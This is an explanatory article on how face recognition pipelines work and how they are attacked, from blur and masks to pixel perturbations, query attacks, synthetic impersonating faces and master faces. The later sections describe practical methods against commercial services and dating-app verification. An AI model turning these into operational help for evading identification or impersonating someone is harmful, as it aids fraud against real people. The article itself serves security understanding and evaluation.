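# Attacks on face recognition, from small image disturbances to altered model parameters

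## How a face recognition system decides, and where an attacker can reach it

Face recognition software identifies a person, or checks a claimed identity, from a picture of the face. Phones use it to unlock, border agencies use it to compare travellers with their passports, and police forces use it to search for a suspect among millions of stored photographs. Modern systems rely on deep neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose numbers a developer has tuned on many example faces. The best systems now make very few mistakes on clear pictures of cooperative people, but an attacker can cause mistakes on purpose by changing either the picture that the network receives or the network itself.

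### From the camera to a decision

Before a face recognition system can recognise anyone, its operator trains or buys a model and then enrols people by storing a photograph of each known person, or a numerical summary of it, in a collection called the gallery. *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of tools that people use against face recognition, treats this preparation and the later recognition of new faces as separate phases. An attacker can interfere in either phase.

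Suppose a camera above an office door takes a picture. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) built a test system of a common design for *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, and the system's dimensions give a sense of what happens to the picture next.

1. A neural network scans the whole picture, 640 by 640 pixels, for faces. For each face it outputs a box (four numbers) and the positions of the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth (ten numbers).
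2. Plain geometry, with no neural network involved, turns and scales the face so that those points sit in standard places. This is alignment.
3. Another network performs the liveness check. It gives the face one score for "live" and one for "spoof", and so tries to stop people who hold up a printed photograph or a screen.
4. A further network turns a face of 112 by 112 pixels into a list of 512 numbers, the embedding.
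5. The system measures how close this embedding lies to those in the gallery and declares a match if the closeness passes a threshold.

Commercial products vary these steps. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a slide deck from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a quality check on the incoming photograph, for instance. But in every version, each step depends on earlier ones, so an early error affects the later steps. If the detector puts the eyes in the wrong place, alignment tilts the face, and the embedding network receives a picture unlike those it was trained on. An attacker who wants a wrong match can therefore target any of several steps.

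### The embedding and the threshold

The embedding is a function of two things:

$$f(x;\theta)$$

Here $x$ is the picture. A colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels is 37,632 numbers, three for each pixel. $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers, usually millions of them, that determine how it turns a picture into an output. The developer's software changes $\theta$ only during training, adjusting it until embeddings point in nearly the same direction for pictures of the same person and in different directions for pictures of different people.

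The embedding model stores no list of names and can produce an embedding for someone who was not in its training data, so an office can enrol a new employee with one photograph and no retraining.

To compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$, many systems use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

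The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

This example uses embeddings of three numbers instead of 512. Anna's entry in the gallery is (2, 1, 2). A new picture of Anna gives (1, 2, 2), and a picture of a stranger gives (2, −2, 1). Each embedding has length 3, because the squares of its numbers add up to 9. The similarity between Anna's new picture and her entry is (2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2) / (3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89. For the stranger it is (2×2 − 1×2 + 2×1) / 9 = 4/9, or about 0.44. With a threshold of 0.6, the door opens for Anna and stays shut for the stranger. A threshold of 0.9 would lock out Anna too, and one of 0.4 would let the stranger in.

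(Le Roux and colleagues' system measures distance and accepts when the distance is small. For embeddings scaled to length 1 this comes to the same thing, since the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos.)

The system's owner chooses the threshold, which Grother calls a matter of policy. A threshold means little outside its own algorithm. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) notes that some developers use scores from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, and that none of these scores is a probability. In one of Grother's examples, two recent algorithms compared photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One gave a score of 6803.72 and the other 0.4118, and both scores were strong matches. Two algorithms from 2014 failed on the same pair.

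### Two tasks and two kinds of error

Verification compares a face with one claimed identity, as when a phone checks that the person unlocking it is its owner. Identification searches a gallery of known faces for a match. Wenger and colleagues note that verification is the special case of identification in which the gallery contains only one identity.

Either task can produce two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. To measure them, NIST runs an algorithm on many pairs of photographs of different people and counts the scores at or above the threshold, then runs it on pairs of the same person and counts the scores below it. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so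 either rate is nearly meaningless without the other.

NIST tests algorithms from all over the world in this way. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a participating vendor's summary of the results as they stood on 19 October 2026, covers one algorithm from each of 451 developers, though not every developer has a result in every test:

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best false non-match rate | Median false non-match rate |
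|---|---|---|---|
| Police mugshots with each other | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with a difference of 45 degrees or more in head turn | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border photos with each other | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo with unattended kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

These are the error rates without an attack. The gap between the best and the median developer is wide, so an attack's success against a middling model may be poor evidence that it would work on a leading one. Accuracy also depends on the camera. The best algorithm on kiosk pictures does worse than the median algorithm on visa and border photographs, even with a looser false match rate.

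Identification adds a difficulty, because each search gives the system many chances to be wrong. Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, as Grother records. For a phone with one enrolled face that is strict. Now put the same rate to work on a gallery of a million people and search for a stranger who is not among them. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

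$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-1}\approx 0.63$$

or 63%. With a gallery of a thousand it would be 0.1%. With 12 million, the size of the largest gallery in NIST's tests, a false match would be all but certain. To bring the chance down to one in a thousand for a gallery of a million, the operator needs a false match rate of about one in a billion for each comparison, and has to accept the extra missed matches that come with so strict a threshold.

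Comparisons are not really independent, though, because false matches are concentrated among some people. Identical twins are the obvious example, but broader groups are affected too. Grother reports results for one commercial algorithm at a fixed threshold with a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, pairs from Eastern Europe matched falsely about once in 24,000 comparisons, and pairs from West Africa about once in 1,550.

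If half of all strangers run no risk and the other half run double the average risk, the first half never match and the second half match with a probability of 86%. The overall probability then falls from 63% to 43%. The simple formula can therefore overstate the overall probability of a match and badly understate it for some strangers.

Leading algorithms nevertheless cope with large galleries. Grother put his 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people and used ten algorithms to search it with other photographs of himself. Some searches ranked him first with a high score, including one with a photograph from 2021 and one with his head turned 90 degrees. With at least one other photograph, he was not among the first 50 candidates. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor that announced first place in NIST's 12-million-person test, reports that its errors in searches of border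 photographs fell by more than 40% from its 2025 entry.

Some operators have a person review possible matches instead of relying on a strict threshold. In what Grother calls investigation, the threshold is zero and the system returns a fixed number of candidates, say the eight most similar, for a reviewer to look through. Police searches often work like this. A wanted person who lowers their similarity score can still be found if their photograph comes up fourth in the list, and an impostor has to get past a reviewer who can see both faces.

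### Dodging and impersonation

Dodging means making the system fail to recognise a person, and impersonation means making it mistake one person for another. In NIST's examples, someone who was refused a visa and reapplies under a new name benefits if the search misses the old record, while a stowaway at an aircraft gate benefits from a false match with any passenger on the list.

A dodger needs the similarity between their embedding and their own gallery entry to drop below the threshold, and moving the embedding in almost any direction will do that. An impersonator needs the similarity to one particular entry to rise above the threshold, which is usually harder. In 512 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine very close to zero (the typical deviation is about 0.04), so an embedding moved at random tends to land near nobody's entry. Passing as anyone in a gallery of a few hundred people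 is easier than passing as one named colleague, because any entry will work.

Terms for these attacks are inconsistent. Grother calls impersonation "spoofing" and dodging "evasion". NIST's own taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses "evasion" for any attack that alters the input of a finished model, whichever error the attacker wants to cause, so a paper on evasion may well be about impersonation.

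Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system makes the error that the attacker wants. This rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Le Roux and colleagues score the components separately and multiply three figures: how well the detector finds the altered faces, the share of those faces that pass the liveness check, and the share of those that then match falsely. If the figures were 90%, 80% and 70%, the whole attack would succeed about half the time, while a study of the embedding model alone would report 70%. Much of the literature tests only the embedding model, so its success rates are often best read as upper limits for a full system. The rate also depends on the match threshold, since a lax threshold raises it for impersonation attacks and a strict one raises it for dodging.

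Evaluations of attacks that alter the model also report benign accuracy, the model's accuracy on people whom the attack does not target. An operator will quickly replace an altered model that fails on everyone, so the more worrying altered models are those that keep their benign accuracy.

### Changing the picture or changing the model

When a new picture $x$ meets a gallery entry $g$, the system computes

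$$\cos\big(f(x;\theta),\,g\big)$$

and compares the result with the threshold. Most of what an attacker can do is visible in that expression.

An input attack changes $x$ and leaves the model unchanged. The attacker might cover part of the face, wear a printed pattern, or feed in a file with a perturbation, which is a change to the pixels calculated to push the embedding in a chosen direction. Each new picture is a new $x$, so the attacker has to repeat the work, or at least wear the same item again. When the attacker stops, the system goes back to normal.

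A parameter attack changes $\theta$. The model uses the same parameters for every picture, so a single change affects every later picture that meets its condition. The condition may be a particular person's face or a trigger, which is a pattern in the picture that activates a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that someone planted in the model). If the condition is a face, that person can walk up to the camera without wearing anything on their face or carrying a special file. However, the attacker needs access to the model's parameters, which someone who can only stand in front of the camera does not normally have.

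The gallery entry $g$ is an embedding that $f$ computed at enrolment. If the operator stored it before somebody altered $\theta$, the system compares new embeddings from the altered model with old ones from the clean model. If the operator then recomputes the gallery from photographs, both embeddings come from the altered model. The same edit can have different effects in the two cases, so a study that tests only one does not show what happens in the other. An attacker can also target $g$ directly by corrupting the reference photograph, without altering the model or the live picture taken at the border. Grother describes one such attack, morphing, in which an applicant submits a passport photograph blended from two faces so that both people can travel on the document.

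Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks by when they happen, which nearly matches the division between input and parameters. Evasion attacks happen at deployment, and poisoning attacks happen during training. In data poisoning, the attacker controls some of the training examples, while in model poisoning, the attacker controls the parameters. Backdoors that enter through training data involve both stages, since the attacker has to plant the trigger during training and then show it to the finished model.

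The taxonomy fits a dishonest supplier who ships a doctored model. It fits less well when an intruder edits the file of a model already in service or disturbs the memory of the machine that runs it, because training is over by then and the taxonomy leaves attacks on the underlying platform to conventional computer security. For face recognition, it is more useful to classify attacks by whether $x$ or $\theta$ changed than by when the change happened.

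### What to ask of an attack

A pair of patterned glasses and an edited model file are hard to compare until one puts the same questions to both.

- What must the attacker touch? It could be only their own face, or the connection behind the camera, the enrolment desk, the training data, the model file or the computer's memory.
- What must they know? A white-box attack uses knowledge of the model's parameters and a black-box attack does without, perhaps by sending in pictures and watching the answers. Vassilev and colleagues set the bar for white-box higher, at full knowledge of the system including its training data, and call the wide middle ground gray-box.
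- What must they compute? The range runs from nothing at all to the training of a whole model.
- What must they wear or submit at the camera, and would a guard find it odd?
- How long does the effect last?
- Who could notice?

An attacker who can rewrite the model file can perhaps also rewrite the gallery or lower the threshold, neither of which requires any mathematics. A parameter attack is therefore interesting mainly where the attacker can't use those simpler methods, or where the operator monitors the gallery and threshold more closely than the model.

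The answer to the last question depends on where the attacker makes the change. A guard can see a mask, and the operator can compare a model file with a trusted copy. A routine accuracy test is a much weaker safeguard than it sounds, because it can miss a failure that affects only one person. If an operator tests a model on 10,000 people, with the same number of pictures of each, and the model fails every time on one of them, the false non-match rate rises by 0.01 percentage points. That is far smaller than the 0.64-point gap between the best developer and the median one in the comparison of visa and border photographs.

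## Blur, noise, compression and covered faces

The easiest ways to change the picture need no computer. A person can look at the floor, walk quickly, wear a scarf and sunglasses, or stand with a bright window behind them. Fog, dirty lenses and heavy file compression do similar damage without anyone intending it. These disturbances are ordinary in the sense that nobody calculated them against the model, so they would look the same whatever its parameters were. An attack that is calculated against the model is worth the extra effort only if it works better than they do.

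### What the damage does, and to which step

Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours (along a line, if movement caused the blur), which erases fine detail such as the edge of an eyelid. Low resolution has much the same effect. A common measure of resolution is the number of pixels between the centres of the pupils, and *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) notes that low values can significantly degrade the performance of even leading systems. JPEG compression also discards fine detail, though usually less of it. Noise adds random errors to the pixels, and dim light makes it worse because the camera has to amplify a weak signal.

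Overexposure erases differences between bright pixels. Pixel values stop at 255, so if overexposure adds 60 to skin tones of 200, 230 and 250, all three become 255 and no later processing can recover the differences. Masks and sunglasses cover whole regions of the face, and a turned head hides one side and shifts the features on the other.

The detector may miss a damaged face, so that no embedding is produced, or it may misplace the facial features, which spoils the alignment. Even if detection and alignment both work, the embedding network may receive a face with too little detail.

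In *OODFace*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied 20 kinds of damage, at five levels of severity, to 6,000 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set. Half of the pairs show the same person, so guessing scores 50%. For the 19 open models they tested, they aligned the faces before damaging them, so those scores measure only the embedding. The three commercial services they tested also had to find the face in each photograph.

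The table gives averages over the five levels for two of the open models, AdaFace (2022) and TopoFR (2024), and for Tencent's commercial service.

| Damage | AdaFace accuracy | TopoFR accuracy | Samples Tencent refused | Tencent accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0% | 99.8% |
| JPEG compression | 99.5% | 99.2% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| Brightness | 99.7% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.6% |
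| Contrast | 99.1% | 94.8% | 4.6% | 99.3% |
| Motion blur | 94.1% | 93.6% | 1.2% | 98.9% |
| Defocus blur | 87.3% | 85.5% | 5.6% | 96.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.7% | 82.2% | 48.9% | 95.9% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise (stray black and white pixels) | 87.1% | 70.7% | 86.0% | 66.6% |
| Random blocks over the face | 98.4% | 98.1% | 40.4% | 98.8% |

Compression and brightness have little effect here. Blur mostly passes Tencent's detector but degrades the embedding. Noise and covering blocks often stop the service earlier, typically with a message that it has detected no face. A test of the embedding model alone would not reveal these failures. Random blocks lowered AdaFace's score by about one point, yet they made Tencent's service reject two in five samples.

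Kang and colleagues call most models' accuracy losses from sensor faults, including defocus blur, negligible. Their figures support this for colour shifts and pixelation but not for defocus blur, which lowered AdaFace's accuracy by more than 12 points. Accuracy on clean pictures is also a poor guide to accuracy on blurred ones. FaceNet, a 2015 model with one of the lower clean scores, reached 94.3% under defocus blur, higher than the other 18 models.

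The benchmark's results for changes in the person's appearance are more doubtful. AdaFace scored between 96.5% and 96.8% on all eight changes of age, expression and head pose, which the researchers produced with the same generative editing method. It scored above 99% on added glasses and makeup, which they produced with other methods. The similarity of the eight lower scores suggests that the editing itself caused much of the drop. NIST's comparison of visa and border photographs is better evidence on turned heads. In that comparison, a turn of 45 degrees or more made the median developer's false non-match rate about five times as high.

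*Restore What Matters* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art systems can lose ten percentage points or more of verification accuracy on surveillance and long-range images. On faces filmed through turbulent air, restoring the images with a standard network before passing them to a leading face matcher brought little improvement and made some measures worse. A version of the network designed for recognition improved every measure by over 3%.

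A sharper picture doesn't necessarily contain more information about the person. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a police officer pasted facial features from other, sharper photographs onto a poor picture of a suspect and then ran the search.

### Masks

The pandemic prompted NIST to test face recognition on covered faces at scale. In July 2020, NIST reported that even the best of 89 algorithms from before the pandemic failed on 5% to 50% of masked faces. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) added newer algorithms that November in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, bringing the total to 152. They drew masks digitally onto border photographs and compared them with unmasked photographs from visa and other immigration applications. Today's algorithms may do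 considerably better, but few later tests are as large or as carefully controlled.

At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the most accurate algorithms had a false non-match rate of about 0.3% on uncovered faces and about 5% on faces in the largest mask, which hid around 70% of the face. Some algorithms that did well on uncovered faces failed to match between 10% and 40% of masked ones. For the median newer algorithm, a mask worn below the nose multiplied the false non-match rate by about 6, a normally worn mask by 20, and one reaching almost to the eyes by 30. Many algorithms made more errors on black and red masks than on white and light-blue ones, for unknown reasons.

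Some of these failures happened before the algorithm compared any embeddings. A few algorithms produced usable results for almost no masked pictures, and Ngan and colleagues warn that an algorithm can locate the face wrongly and still produce an embedding. A second attempt, which usually helps someone who blinked or looked away, may not help if the algorithm consistently fails on masks.

Digital masks fit better than real ones, and they can't reproduce the overexposure of the eyes that occurs when a dark mask changes a camera's light reading. NIST continued the test after 2020 and eventually received 263 submissions, according to Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*.

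### Which parts of the face carry identity

Whether the nose was covered made a large difference in NIST's test. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examined the regions of the face more directly. In one experiment, an optimiser chose which tenth of the image to alter to reduce the person's similarity to their own unaltered photograph. Altering that tenth could be enough to stop the model from recognising the person. This is a worst case, since the optimiser used the model to choose the area, while a hand or a lock of hair covers part of the face by chance.

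In another experiment, Chen and colleagues blanked out the same region in both photographs of 1,000 pairs of different people and measured how similar the embeddings became. Blanking the eyes and nose made the embeddings much more similar, while blanking the mouth or a cheek had less effect. The researchers conclude that the model distinguishes people mainly by a few local features, and that users should keep their eyes and nose uncovered both when they enrol and when the system later checks their face.

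The ranking of regions is believable and fits NIST's finding about noses. The size of the effect is less certain, because these experiments used MobileFace, which has only 1.2 million parameters, and because identical blank patches may themselves make two pictures more similar. The best algorithms in NIST's test still recognised about 95% of people with most of the face hidden.

### Why the usual result is a missed match

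Damage removes the details that keep a new embedding close to the person's own gallery entry. Nothing in the damage refers to anybody else, so there is no reason for the embedding to move towards a particular stranger. (A perturbation computed against the model is another matter, because its maker can choose the direction.)

In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) blurred or shrank new pictures and searched for them in a gallery of good ones. With three different models, the similarity scores between pictures of the same person fell, while those between different people barely changed.

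The searches nevertheless began to rank the wrong person first. With the heaviest blur, a stranger came first in over 1% of searches for women, and with faces reduced to 28 by 28 pixels, in more than 10%. This happened because the right person's score dropped below that of the best stranger, while strangers' scores hardly rose. A threshold would turn many of these errors into missed matches, but a system that always returns its top candidates will show the stranger to a reviewer.

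Cuellar and colleagues generated artificial faces, damaged them and searched for them in galleries of 167, using a fixed threshold. False negatives (missed matches) increased with the damage, most of all with blur and low resolution, and the highest false negative rate was about 20 times the highest false positive rate. In most cases, false positives were most common near the original quality and became rarer as the pictures got worse. The gallery held the undamaged original of each picture, so searches with two separate photographs of a real person would probably miss more matches.

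Chen and colleagues surveyed 73 users of face recognition. 81% said a system had failed to recognise them at least once, and 48% said one had mistaken them for somebody else. These percentages are shares of users who recalled such an error, not error rates.

### When poor pictures resemble each other

However, Cuellar and colleagues found many false positives when contrast was low or brightness was too high. Grother (2021) also attributes some false matches to overexposure.

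Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021) offer a mechanism in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*. They took 10,000 faces, damaged a tenth of them in various ways, and had a clustering program group the embeddings. The damaged pictures of different people gathered in one cluster, more than a hundred times larger than any other, rather than each landing between the person shown and that person's nearest neighbours. The cluster included blurred, covered and low-resolution faces, which don't look alike to a human eye. Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, also found that some hard-to-recognise, very small faces lie close to such a cluster.

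A simplified calculation shows how the same damage can produce both kinds of error. Let $a$ and $b$ be the clean embeddings of Anna and Ben, and let $u$ be the centre of the cluster of ruined faces. Suppose that all three have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other, and that damage turns each person's embedding by an angle $\varphi$ towards $u$:

$$a'=\cos\varphi\,a+\sin\varphi\,u,\qquad b'=\cos\varphi\,b+\sin\varphi\,u$$

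The similarities are then

$$\cos(a',a)=\cos\varphi,\qquad \cos(a',b)=0,\qquad \cos(a',b')=\sin^2\varphi$$

At 60 degrees these are 0.5, 0 and 0.75. With a threshold of 0.6, Anna's damaged picture matches neither her own good picture nor Ben's good one, but it does match Ben's damaged one.

NIST's mask results follow the same pattern. A mask on the new picture alone usually lowered the false match rate by less than a factor of two. With masks on both pictures, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold, though two algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, kept the rate about constant.

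An impostor gains little from this. At a threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, even a hundredfold increase would give a masked stranger about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing as one chosen person, and only if that person enrolled in a mask. Against a gallery of 1,000 masked entries, the chance of matching someone would be about 63% after a hundredfold increase and 10% after a tenfold one (again treating the comparisons as independent), but the impostor couldn't choose whom to match.

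Dodging is much more practical. It requires some influence over how the camera captures the face, but no knowledge of the model or computing. But it is unreliable against the best algorithms, and a guard may well notice someone who covers most of their face indoors.

### Quality checks and refusals

An operator can check the quality of a picture before trusting the match. The international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5 sets out checks for sharpness, motion blur, compression, visible eyes, a covered mouth or face, and pose, and Yang (2023) maps these checks onto the defects in NIST's tests. When a picture fails a check, the software can give an instruction, such as to face forward or remove glasses. Yang, Grother and colleagues (2025) found in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* that every algorithm submitted had some success at measuring such defects.

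Instructions help when the person being photographed caused the defect. Grother (2021) distinguishes these defects from those in the camera or lighting, which persist until someone changes the installation.

Deng and colleagues use the cluster of ruined faces as a quality check. They score a picture's embedding $f$ by its distance from the cluster's centre $u$, $e = 1 - u\cdot f$, and the system returns "unsure" when $e$ is below 0.60. Counting every "unsure" as a non-match cut the error rate by 58% on a benchmark of single images, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. Fewer true matches are missed because removing the false matches between ruined pictures lets the operator loosen the threshold for all other pictures without exceeding the same false match rate.

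A face search always ranks somebody first, even if the right person never enrolled. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check the top candidate when the gallery holds several photographs of each person. The candidate's other photographs should also rank near the top if the match is correct, but should be scattered further down if it came from a chance resemblance in expression or lighting. A small network trained on the ranks of three of these other photographs could tell the two cases apart for pictures that were blurred, shrunken or distorted by turbulence and for people in sunglasses, provided that the face matcher was modern.

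Refusing to judge a picture is safe at a locked door, because the person stays outside. When a street camera is used to look for a wanted person, however, discarding the picture helps that person avoid recognition, and there is no way to request another. Le Roux and colleagues note that quality checks are usually unsuitable for forensic or unconstrained images.

Video gives a camera operator a better chance of recognising someone. When Deng and colleagues combined several pictures of one person and gave more weight to the more recognisable ones, verification errors were 24% lower than with a plain average. Someone trying to avoid recognition then has to spoil nearly every frame, since a few clear ones may be enough for a match.

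## Pixel changes computed against the model

If an attacker can work out how the score responds to each pixel, a change too faint to see can push the embedding towards a chosen person's gallery entry, or away from the attacker's own. Ordinary noise is much less effective because it moves the embedding in no useful direction.

### How tiny changes add up

Write $s(x)$ for the score $\cos(f(x;\theta),\,g)$ that compares a picture $x$ with a gallery entry $g$. An impersonator takes the target's entry as $g$ and looks for a perturbation $\delta$, with one number for each value in the picture, that solves

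$$\max_{\delta}\; s(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i$$

A dodger takes their own entry as $g$ and minimises $s$ instead. The bound $\varepsilon$ keeps the change hard to see. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) allowed each pixel value to change by at most 8 or 12 on the scale from 0 to 255.

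During training, software calculates how the model's output depends on each parameter. The same calculation for the pixels gives the gradient $\nabla s$, which for a colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels is a list of 37,632 numbers. Each number is the rate at which the score rises as one value in the picture rises. For a small perturbation,

$$s(x+\delta)-s(x)\approx\nabla s\cdot\delta=\lVert\nabla s\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\alpha$$

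where $\alpha$ is the angle between the perturbation and the gradient. A perturbation along the gradient has $\cos\alpha=1$. For a random direction in $n$ dimensions the average of $\cos^2\alpha$ is $1/n$, because the squared cosines with $n$ perpendicular axes add up to 1. The typical size of the cosine is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{37{,}632}}\approx\frac{1}{194}$$

Random noise typically moves the score about 1/194 as much as a change of equal length along the gradient, and half the time it moves the score in the wrong direction.

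The stranger in the earlier example scored 0.44 at a door with a threshold of 0.6. If changing any one value by a single grey level shifts the score by 0.00001, then moving all 37,632 values one level in whichever direction raises the score adds about 0.38. The stranger then scores 0.82 and gets in. Moving each value one level up or down at random would change the score by only about 0.002, because the shifts mostly cancel.

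Real gradients are less even than this, so with a limit on every value, the advantage over random noise is somewhat smaller. It is a factor of about 155 if the gradient's numbers follow a bell curve. The straight-line approximation also fails as the picture moves away from $x$, so attack programs take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

### With the model and without it

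Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, doubt that white-box attacks are common in practice, since developers don't usually publish their models' parameters. But if an operator uses an open model, an attacker can download it too.

Croft and colleagues gave the attacker the parameters of ArcFace, an open embedding model, and tried to make it fail to recognize people in 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities. Three attacks succeeded almost every time when the system used the same face detector as the attacker. With a different detector, the success rate fell as low as 22%, even though the attacker still knew the embedding model. Detectors crop faces differently, so the pixel changes end up in the wrong places. Computing the changes over several detectors and resizing methods at once improved success by up to 27%.

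Some attacks drop the limit on each pixel and instead make small visible edits to age, pose or lighting. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, used an image generator to search for such edits and tested them on seven open models. The models recognised at least 97% of people in unaltered pictures. With the largest edits, they recognised 46% on average in one test set and 37% in another, but human viewers also struggled to identify people in those pictures. With more moderate edits, the models still recognised between 53% and 79%. The tests used a lax threshold that allowed one false match in 100, which makes dodging harder.

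An attacker without the parameters can compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one. Transfer is possible because models trained for the same task tend to use similar features, but its success varies widely. Shapira and colleagues found that their own edits transferred well, while those of an older method, DiffPrivate, sometimes hardly transferred. Against one model with a different architecture from the substitutes, DiffPrivate cut recognition to 49% when the attacker had that model, but only to between 90% and 97% when the attacker had a substitute.

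Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) report in *Adv-TGD* that their impersonation attack succeeds 85.9% of the time on average when transferred to four open models, 16 percentage points more than a method that adds noise to the pixels. They adapt an image generator separately for each pair of attacker and target, and the edits concentrate on the parts of the face that matter most for recognition. This is weak evidence about a leading commercial system, because two of the four models are FaceNet, from 2015, and the very small MobileFace.

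Querying the real system gives better information if it returns scores. The attacker makes a small change, sees whether the score changes, and repeats this many times to estimate the gradient. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal, 2021) tested four such attacks on 500 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same person. The attacks tried to stop the model from matching the two photographs. The FaceNet-type model's match threshold was a distance of 1.14, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.35 for embeddings of length 1. The attacks needed between about 900 and 5,300 queries on average, depending on the method and the size of change allowed.

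One attack succeeded on 99.8% of pairs with an average of 1,674 queries, and viewers asked whether a picture had been altered did little better than chance. Another reached the same success rate with 1,121 queries, but viewers judged 97% of pictures correctly. No attack reached 100% success without noticeable changes to the pictures. The queries would also be noticeable, since few legitimate users submit a thousand nearly identical portraits.

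### Synthetic faces that match a chosen person

An impersonator can generate a new face instead of starting from an existing photograph. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) create a face that looks quite unlike the target, such as a woman's face for a male target, but that the system accepts as the target.

This is possible because of the geometry of embeddings. Scaled to length 1, they lie on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Kim and colleagues present evidence that faces with a shared attribute, such as women's faces, fill a smaller sphere that spans only $k$ of those dimensions. For a random target, the squared cosine between the target's embedding and the nearest point on the smaller sphere averages $k/d$. The typical similarity is then about

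$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}=\sqrt{\frac{100}{512}}\approx 0.44$$

for $k=100$ and embeddings of 512 numbers. The open models in these experiments had thresholds of around 0.2, so somewhere among the women's faces there is usually one that matches the man. A network that turns embeddings back into pictures can draw it.

A commercial service doesn't reveal its embeddings but may return a confidence score for any two pictures. Kim and colleagues used Amazon's CompareFaces service to compare each target with 100 prepared faces, and the scores were enough to locate the target in an embedding space. The prepared faces don't depend on earlier scores, so the queries lack the gradual adjustment that makes other query attacks detectable. The table shows results for 500 celebrities, with ranges over five attributes (two of gender and three of race). Amazon sets a default threshold of 0.8 and recommends 0.99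 for law enforcement.

| Attack on CompareFaces | Success at 0.8 | Success at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a substitute, no queries | 22–63% | 1–7% |
| 100 scores for each target | 92–99% | 9–41% |

The strict threshold rejects most of these faces, but 41% would still be an alarming rate for a police search. The highest rates came from faces generated to fit a racial category. For faces generated to fit a gender, the highest rate at 0.99 was about 15%, close to the 13.7% that Kim and colleagues found with other photographs.

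The count of 100 also excludes the scores the attacker first needs from comparing the prepared faces with one another, which makes 4,950 pairs. The same scores can be used for every later target, so the extra work matters little to someone who attacks many people. Without these scores, success at 0.99 stayed below 1.5%.

Kim and colleagues then tested the faces on the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. They generated profile pictures to match their own selfies, uploaded them, and took the apps' live face checks themselves. The accounts received verification badges, although the person in the profile picture could differ from the person at the camera even in gender. On Tinder the attack worked only partly. The liveness check could not detect the attack because a real person was at the camera and the false picture was the reference.

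### Faces that match many people

An attacker who doesn't care whom they impersonate can look for a master face, one that matches as many people as possible. Embeddings are spread unevenly over the sphere, so a face in a crowded region can match more people than one elsewhere. Early master faces exploited this, but follow-up studies found that against modern systems they did no better than a random stranger's face.

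Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, revived the master-face attack for systems built on a commercial service. The attacker buys access to the same service and uses its scores to map how faces are distributed in its embedding space. The map may be rotated relative to the real embeddings, but rotation leaves distances unchanged, so the map still shows which regions are crowded. The attacker then picks a few positions that together have the most neighbours and generates faces for them. Mapping Amazon's service cost about $100, and the attacker did not need to know anything about the people enrolled in the target system.

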